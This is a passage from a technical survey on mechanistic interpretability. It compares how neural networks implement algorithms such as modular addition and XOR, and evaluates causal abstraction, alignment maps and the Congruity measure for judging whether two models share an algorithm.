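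The second metric, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over many cases. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the vectors, so changing either one has the same effect and the metric is 1. For the Clock formula, the similarity for a single pair is $\cos(2\pi k(a-b)/59)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary Transformer 0.33, so even the supposed Clock network did not closely match a pure Clock.

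They then trained many Transformers with attention between these two extremes. Networks with mostly constant attention used the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly trained attention used the Clock. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and shifted as the networks became wider. Some networks may have used a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. The result looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, because a small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm from the same data.

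Later work made the output scores look less reliable as evidence. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle. If $s$ is half the answer's angle and $\gamma$ is the candidate's angle, the neurons together approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\,\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(2s-\gamma).$$

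Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues also found that the scores from supposed Pizza networks were closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula. They attribute this to the doubled frequencies, which fill in the weak spots. So a network can add vectors internally and still produce scores like a Clock's.

The two formulas are also hard to tell apart by how well they fit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial Pizza scores and found that Clock-type terms explained 81% of the variance in those scores.

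### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all carry out the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to the set 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Evenly spaced sets like these are called cosets.

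The theorem does not help directly with 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency $f$. To move one place round that circle, one adds the step $d$ for which $fd$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. For frequency 17 the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. For the three frequencies in the Pizza network above, the numbers within two places of 12 are:

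| Frequency | Step | Approximate coset around 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 57, 5, 12, 19, 26 |
| 3 | 20 | 31, 51, 12, 32, 52 |
| 44 | 55 (the same as −4) | 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 |

Only 12 appears in more than one row. Real neurons respond to a much wider stretch of the circle, and more strongly near its middle, so the network adds up scores instead of requiring a strict overlap. The right answer scores well at every frequency, while a wrong answer may score well at one and badly at another.

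This needs surprisingly few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues model the total score as a sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies, so that the right answer scores $m$. They prove that it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$, with a probability of at least $\rho$, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a margin above 10% of the maximum score when $n=59$, and eight are enough when $n=5{,}900$. In the experiments, the number of frequencies in both kinds of Transformer and in MLPs also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

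They found that almost every neuron in the first layer computes one cosine of $a$ plus one cosine of $b$, at the same frequency. Many networks kept perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons with these fitted curves. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which does have exact cosets, also tended to use the frequencies that match them.

MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception to the logarithmic pattern. They use every available frequency, which is 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding a layer or learned embeddings sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not that training will produce networks that use only a few.

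The unified account is also compatible with the original distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza could likewise be two implementations of one algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues could accept that while still claiming that the two differ.

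### Discs and tori

A study from December 2025 by many of the same researchers goes further. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the networks labelled Clock and Pizza do not differ in this way at all. The study starts from the formula for a first-layer neuron before its ReLU,

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are the neuron's own phases. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

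$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

The expressions in brackets are the coordinates of the Pizza vector. A group of such neurons therefore encodes only the Pizza vector, and the points for all the pairs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons encode each number's position separately, in four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock would put all the points on a single circle, but neurons of this form cannot do that.

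To identify the shapes, the study uses Betti numbers, which count the holes of different dimensions:

| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers analyzed the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the activations of a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency, and the activations formed a disc. An MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings gave the same result. But an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side needed four directions, each explaining about 25% of the variance, and its activations formed a torus.

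Betti numbers from 100 training runs of each design mostly showed the same division in the first layer. In deeper networks, the representations in the later layers of all four designs tended towards a circle, with each answer at its own place on it.

The disc in the supposed Clock network is strong evidence against the 2023 description of its first layer. The variance and the formula matter more than the Betti numbers, which are the same for a disc, a straight line and a solid ball.

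The two kinds of Transformer still differ. The study compared how each 2023 metric was distributed across many networks, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are the same. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between Transformers with constant and trained attention was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between constant-attention Transformers and the side-by-side MLP. For distance irrelevance, the figures were 0.21 and 1.23. The study describes the two Transformers as very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 for gradient symmetricity.

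Some first-layer neurons in the Transformers with trained attention also contain a term that depends directly on $a+b$, as neurons in a Clock would. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that both kinds of Transformer contain both patterns, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the output.

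Nanda, Zhong and their co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 papers. Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the Clock, also co-wrote the 2024 study by Yip and colleagues, but it predates those papers.

### A finding or a choice of abstraction?

The 2025 papers also count the torus network as using the same algorithm as the others. Their argument is that a disc is a projection of a torus, since adding the coordinates of the two numbers turns one into the other. They propose that all the networks compute one map from the torus to the circle,

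$$(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha,\cos\beta,\sin\beta)\mapsto(\cos(\alpha+\beta),\sin(\alpha+\beta)),$$

through different intermediate shapes.

This map is just modular addition written in angles. Any network that starts with numbers on circles and ends with the right answer on a circle has computed it, whatever happened in between. Even a pure Clock, which does not occur naturally according to the topological study, would count as the same algorithm. The networks agree at this level because the chosen description leaves out the intermediate steps.

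The claim about approximate cosets is more informative, because it would be false of a network that had memorised all 3,481 answers. But it still covers networks that differ measurably. The torus network's neurons respond about equally to every pair of numbers, while the disc networks' neurons respond weakly to nearly opposite pairs. If one restricted both kinds of network to a single frequency and added noise, a disc network should make most of its mistakes on questions like 5 + 34, and the torus network should not.

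In November 2026, Sager and colleagues still treated Clock and Pizza as different algorithms. They trained MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side on addition modulo 31 and measured a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. They concluded that none of these networks used the Pizza algorithm. The topological study also found high distance irrelevance in side-by-side networks, but the two papers disagree on whether Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms.

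The answer therefore changes with the level of description:

| Level | Transformers with constant and trained attention | Either Transformer and the side-by-side MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Approximate cosets at a few frequencies | Same | Same |
| Shape of first-layer activations | Same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
| Effect of $a-b$ on the right answer's score | Similar, with some differences | Mostly different |
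| Formulas of single neurons | Same for most neurons | Same form, different phases |

Choosing one row as the level that matters requires a criterion for when two networks share an algorithm, and researchers have proposed several formal criteria. The fourth row is more useful than the second for predicting mistakes, but the second may be enough to tell whether a method of analysis will carry over to a new network.

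### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks that combine permutations, or reorderings. The network is given two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and has to work out the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, using what mathematicians call a representation, and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, instead concluded that the neurons detect sets of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

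Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both observations are true of the same neurons. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. A neuron's input weights depend on where a reordering sends one of these vectors, so all reorderings that send it to the same place get the same weight, and those reorderings form a coset. On this account the two explanations are largely compatible, although McCracken and colleagues describe the coset work as having refuted the claim that representations are universal.

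Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to use it to prove that a network is accurate in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 questions. Across the 100 networks they trained, proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every question, and 0% for the rest. Many of those remaining networks differed from Wu and colleagues' explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a tighter calculation based on the same explanation might have guaranteed a higher accuracy.

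They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network where that explanation could not be right. The effects were in the same direction as before, so these interventions could not confirm the coset explanation.

The arrangement of five vectors may also occur in other architectures. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) found that part of the activations in two LSTMs grouped cosets by the location of one object. The five groups' averages were roughly equidistant points in four dimensions.

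## Mapping models onto a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is one formal criterion for when two networks share an algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then test whether each network responds to interventions as if it contained those variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the central idea as a match in counterfactual behaviour, meaning that changing an intermediate value would have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. This is an external measure of mechanism because the algorithm does not refer to any part of either network.

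### Swapping an intermediate value

Suppose a network sees two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if the two results are the same. An experimenter can run it on one input, called the base, but take the left pair's result from another input, called the source:

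| Input | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: K K, M P | true | false | no |
| Source: D E, S S | false | true | no |
| Base, with the left result from the source | false | false | yes |

Both inputs give "no" on their own, but the swap gives "yes". If a network contains a variable for the left pair, copying the corresponding part of its activations from the source run to the base run should also produce "yes". If that part holds only the final answer, the network will still output "no", because the answer is "no" in both runs. Researchers call this activation swap an interchange intervention.

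### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

The experimenter also needs to know which part of the activations to copy. It may not be a neuron or a group of neurons, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network that computes AND. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

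$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is above zero. The algorithm to test has one variable for each input. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), taking the first variable from the source should change the answer to "true".

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
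| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly $x_1$, and swapping it works.

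The rotation here is an alignment map, a function that translates a model's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. In general it is an invertible function $\phi$ of a layer's activations, with some of its output coordinates reserved for each variable. To swap variable $V$, the experimenter translates both runs, exchanges $V$'s coordinates and translates back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h^{\text{source}})]_V,\ [\phi(h^{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

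Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the map by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues limit $\phi$ to rotations of the axes and keep the network frozen. They train the rotation so that the network's answer after each swap is the one the algorithm gives after the same swap. The score on a set of test swaps is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

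On the task with two pairs, Geiger and colleagues found a map with an IIA of 100% for a small trained network. They got the same score for a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. The algorithm's variable was whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

Further analysis showed that the two perfect scores had different causes. In the language model, the located part could be split into one representation of each word, so it held the information needed to work out the relation but not the relation itself. In the first network, the part that held "the left pair matches" could not be split into representations of the two items. A perfect IIA therefore does not show whether a network has already computed a variable or has only stored together the information needed to compute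 it.

### Comparing two models through one algorithm

A Transformer and a Mamba model can each have an alignment map that doesn't refer to the other model. If both models have a high IIA for the same algorithm, they count as alike with respect to that algorithm, even if they share no parts. Researchers can also compare the scores. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tested a counting algorithm on Transformers. On one version of the task, the IIA for one of the algorithm's variables was 0.88 for Transformers with no position information and 0.80 for those with rotary position encoding.

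The verdict depends on the algorithm, as versions A and B of the XOR network described earlier show. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, their hidden layers match three algorithms as follows:

| Intermediate variables of the algorithm | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one on" and "both on" | matches | cannot match |
| "Only left" and "only right" | cannot match | matches |
| "Exactly one on" | matches | matches |

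No alignment map can match Version B to the first algorithm. Version B's hidden activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so copying them from either input has the same effect. But in the algorithm, with (0, 1) as the base input, copying "both on" from (1, 1) changes the answer to 0, while copying it from (0, 0) leaves the answer at 1.

The third algorithm fits both networks because its only variable is already the answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on sums of three numbers. An algorithm that adds all three numbers at once had a perfect score at every layer. Among the more specific algorithms, the one that adds the first two numbers before the third did best. Finding that two networks fit the same algorithm is therefore more informative if a network could easily fail to match the algorithm's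 predictions.

### The theorem that any algorithm fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any invertible map, they can match any network to any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

| Assumption | Grounds for it |
|---|---|
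| One can list the possible inputs one by one | True of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Provable for Transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Seems to hold in practice, with known theoretical exceptions |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
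| The network solves the task | Otherwise it disagrees with the algorithm before any swap |

The small XOR networks break the second assumption, which is why each could fail to match an algorithm no matter which map was used. Larger networks are less likely to break it. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs to a network trained on the task with two pairs and found no two that produced the same activations.

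The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's work itself:

1. The map gives each activation that an input can produce a code, chosen so that every single coordinate of the code identifies the input.
2. A swap mixes coordinates from two codes. The mixture reveals which inputs they came from, and therefore what the algorithm would answer after the same swap.
3. The inverse map turns the mixture into an activation that no input produces and that makes the network's later layers give that answer.

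There are always enough unused activations for the third step. If an activation leads to an answer, every activation close enough to it leads to the same answer, and there are uncountably many of these. The inputs and swaps can use up only countably many. In effect, the map is a lookup table, and the network only has to turn a suitable activation into an answer.

Such a map would make comparing models meaningless, since any two networks that satisfy the assumptions would match every algorithm for the task and so always count as alike. But the theorem guarantees only that the map exists. A researcher training on a limited number of examples might never find it, or might find a map that fails on new examples.

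### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest picked out individual neurons, the next applied a rotation as in DAS, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They began with the two-pairs task and a network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two results separate in the third layer. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

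For one algorithm, whose only variable was a copy of the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could reach 99% on 1,000 training examples but no more than 55% on 1.28 million. It probably lacked the capacity to memorise that many cases, which the map in the proof would have to do.

The language-model experiment used indirect object identification (IOI) and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the first or the second name is the answer. A non-linear map at the middle layer gave 100% IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, although less accurately than with the same models before training.

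The map needed became simpler with training. In the 410M model, which began to learn the task around step 3,000, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract, a change that the eight-layer map's constant score does not reflect.

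Another experiment had a known right answer. The task was to check three pairs of items and answer "true" if the middle pair matched along with at least one of the others. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "left and middle" and "middle and right", then combines them with "or". The other, And-Or, computes "middle" and "left or right", then combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the variables of one algorithm in their second layer and others to hold those of the other. They then measured the IIA from that layer:

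| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or | linear | about 0.65 | about 1 |
| Either | non-linear | about 1 | about 1 |

The linear map distinguished the two kinds of network, and the non-linear map did not. This supports linear maps, but only for these networks, because training placed each variable in its own set of neurons.

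Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not have. There is no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Several explanations of the same network can also pass a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list the possible circuits and test each one.

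They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places where the network might contain them. One algorithm combined "at least one on" with "not both on", and the other combined "only left" with "only right". Both fitted with an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 ways. These algorithms use the same distinctions as versions A and B, so a trained network with a few more units can be mapped onto either version.

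As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

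Méloux and colleagues describe these explanations as non-identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. The large totals somewhat overstate the difficulty of comparing models, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. A comparison through an algorithm already allows it to be in different places in different models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) treats location as a separate question, noting that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

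A more important problem is that two different algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose both XOR algorithms fit one network, but only the second fits another. A researcher who tests only the second algorithm will call the networks alike, but testing only the first would make them look different. Testing several rival algorithms on both networks would avoid this, but nobody has a systematic way to choose the candidates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 algorithms for XOR alone, using only AND, OR and negation up to a fixed depth.

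They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If an explanation is meant to predict or control a network, several may work equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This reply suits someone who wants to steer a single model, but it is less helpful to someone who claims that two models share a mechanism, because that claim is about which algorithm the models use.

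### Three ways to restrict the map

The most common reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. If a Transformer stored a variable linearly and a recurrent model stored it non-linearly, a linear test would mistake the difference in encoding for a difference in algorithm. Linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

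Another option is to penalise complexity. Researchers who use probes have faced the same choice, and have used control tasks and plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, among other methods. Both methods could apply to alignment maps, and Arora and colleagues have already used control tasks this way. Penalising complexity assumes that the network is more likely to use a variable if a simpler map can find it. Researchers must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and they have no theory for setting that trade-off. With two architectures, they could at least compare how much simpler the required map is for each trained model than for its own untrained version.

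The third reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the random 410M model but still scored 100% on the trained one. A linear map also did fairly well on the trained model. This is the most encouraging result for non-linear maps, because the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

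Held-out tests require the researcher to know what to hold out. New names work for IOI because the algorithm should treat all names alike. On the two-pairs task, the test items were new random vectors, and the random networks still scored above 80%. A failure is also ambiguous, because the map may have been trained badly. Sutter and colleagues could not align one trained 410M model that had learned IOI, even with a non-linear map, and they attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

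### Parasite features in linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) directly challenges the first of these replies. It shows that even a linear map can find a variable that the model does not use. The map does this by linking two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into groups and another that changes the output.

Suppose a layer holds a number $g$, which is 1 after a feminine subject and −1 after a masculine one, and a number $n$, which makes the next verb plural if it is above zero. Nothing connects the two, and $n=-1$ for every singular subject. An experimenter uses the linear map

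$$u=g,\qquad v=n-g$$

and treats $u$ as the variable. For "the man", $u=-1$ and $v=0$. For "the woman", $u=1$. Copying $u$ from the second run to the first gives $u=1$ and $v=0$, and translating back gives $n=v+u=1$. The model now continues "the man" with "are", as if a subject's gender determined the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has two such directions and the inputs in each group lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they made gender control verb number in Pythia-1B by using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

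Their second example is more worrying than the first, whose algorithm nobody would propose for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Taking "no carry" from 18 + 11 and putting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find this variable with rotations, but they did with the slightly more flexible map.

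Several checks suggest that the model does not use the two coordinates found by the map to add. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model may have compensated. The same carry information could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry should not do. The researchers then moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does perform, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

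Two models could therefore both score highly on an algorithm because each has a parasite feature for it. A researcher would need to run such checks on both models before counting them as alike. A perpendicular pair of directions is a warning sign, but unrelated directions need not be perpendicular, so Sutter and colleagues do not treat perpendicularity as a definition. They rely partly on knowing that gender and verb number are unrelated in English, and researchers have no such knowledge for many algorithms inside a language model.

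## Comparing algorithms without stating them

Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm, but nobody can write one down for most of what language models do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the narrower question of whether two models run the same algorithm, whatever it is. They call this property interpretive equivalence. The answer wouldn't explain either model, but it could save work. If a small model and a large one were equivalent on a task, researchers could analyse the small one and apply the findings to the large one. They might also learn that a model handles part of a complex task the same way it handles a simpler task they already understand.

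### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. Any network that the interpretation correctly describes is one of its implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

Version A of the XOR network implements the algorithm that uses "at least one on" and "both on", but version B does not, so that algorithm is not equivalent to any algorithm that version B implements. The definition compares whole sets of networks because a single network can fit several algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues found. Two algorithms that share one implementation may not share all of them.

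### The Congruity procedure

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some with a procedure called Congruity. Each round has five steps:

1. Make two versions of model 1 by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Do the same for model 2.
3. Run the versions on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
4. Check whether a version of model 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a version of model 2. Score 1 if so and 0 if not.
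5. Repeat the check from model 2's side.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average scores from the two sides, the result is

$$\text{congruity}=1-|p_1+p_2-1|.$$

Altering an irrelevant part of a model is meant to produce a new network with the same algorithm. If both models' versions come from the same set of implementations, a version is equally likely to be closer to another version of its own model or to a version of the other model, so each check should come out at 1 about half the time.

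| Model 1's versions closer to each other, $p_1$ | Model 2's versions closer to each other, $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| always (1) | always (1) | 0 |
| half the time (0.5) | half the time (0.5) | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| always (1) | never (0) | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. Suppose all of model 1's versions have the same activations, and model 2's versions each lie at a distance of 1 from them, in mutually perpendicular directions. Model 2's versions are then 1.41 apart, so each is closer to model 1's versions than to the others of model 2. The score is 1, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal such cases.

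The distance between two sets of activations depends on how well a linear map can turn one into the other:

$$d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)=\max\Big(\min_{\|A\|\le 1}\|AH_1-H_2\|,\ \min_{\|B\|\le 1}\|H_1-BH_2\|\Big).$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ contain the activations of all the layers. The maps $A$ and $B$ may rotate or shrink these activations but not stretch them. The distance is the larger of the two errors, so it is small only when the fit is good in both directions.

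The score also depends on how much the experimenter alters each model, even when the two original models stay the same. For example, suppose activations are points on a line, with model 1 at 0 and model 2 at 10. If the alterations move each version by at most 1, siblings are always closer and congruity is 0. If they spread the versions evenly up to 20 on either side of each model, congruity is about 0.9.

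### Six known algorithms

The first experiment used a task with known algorithms. A network reads ten numbers between 1 and 10 and decides whether each number appears exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised six ways to do this. Four sort the list first but differ in how they check it. One, for example, tests whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are the same.

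They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into Transformers, and trained 100 further networks to follow each program. The networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and between 32 and 2,048 activations per token. The training method, taken from *InterpBench* (2024), teaches a network to respond to interventions as the program would, and to keep its output unchanged when an experimenter alters parts with no counterpart in the program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

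Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score may also reflect how similar two different algorithms are. The 0.43 average appears to include comparisons of each sorting method with itself. If those comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different sorting methods was only about 0.24.

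The high scores for matching algorithms are weaker evidence than they appear. If all the versions come from one pool of 100 networks, each check has a 50% chance of going either way, regardless of what the distance measures, so a score near 1 is almost guaranteed. The low scores between algorithms are more informative because the measure still distinguished the algorithms even though the networks varied greatly in size.

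### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification (IOI). Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model by altering attention heads outside its IOI circuit. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same sentence with the two names swapped. They measured distances over 200 sentences.

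Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two mixed pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, scored higher than the others. Sun and Toneva could not explain this, but they suggest that the models' name mover heads may be subtly similar.

They consider the overall result a success because earlier circuit studies, as they read them, found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. But Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia uses much the same types of head as GPT-2, except that its copy suppression heads have the opposite effect. They also found that the circuit in the 160M Pythia model lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger Pythia models. If a missing type of head makes the algorithm different, the Pythia models should not all match, and if it doesn't, there is less reason to expect Pythia and GPT-2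 to differ.

The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and the way they encode word order, any of which could make their activations differ. Repeating the comparison on induction, where circuits seem more alike across models, would help test this. If congruity between the families were still about 0.13, the measure would probably reflect differences between the families rather than between their algorithms.

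### Next-token prediction and parts of speech

The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the model labels a new word after seeing examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". In the other, it predicts the next token in 100 sentences from web pages. Sun and Toneva found the attention heads that mattered most for labelling, then compared that circuit's activations with the model's activations before different kinds of next token.

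Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. Articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from the average. Sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets or quotation marks scored higher, with a medium effect size. The effect was small for punctuation in general and for opening brackets. Sun and Toneva had expected tokens that depend mainly on syntax to resemble part-of-speech labelling, and the results broadly fit this expectation.

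The fit is loose, however. They argue that a model can predict a closing bracket with a very simple rule, but such a rule need not involve parts of speech. The scores are also hard to compare between experiments. The comparison between labelling words and predicting arbitrary tokens scored 0.48, above the 0.43 average for the sorting methods, though nobody claims that those two tasks use the same algorithm.

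### Interpretive compression

To turn the principle into mathematics, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two sets of implementations. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets for interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, the distance is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=\max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2}d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1}d(F,G)\Big).$$

One finds each implementation's nearest neighbour in the other set and takes the largest of these distances. Interpretive compression is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation:

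$$\kappa(A)=\sup_{F,F'\in I}d(F,F').$$

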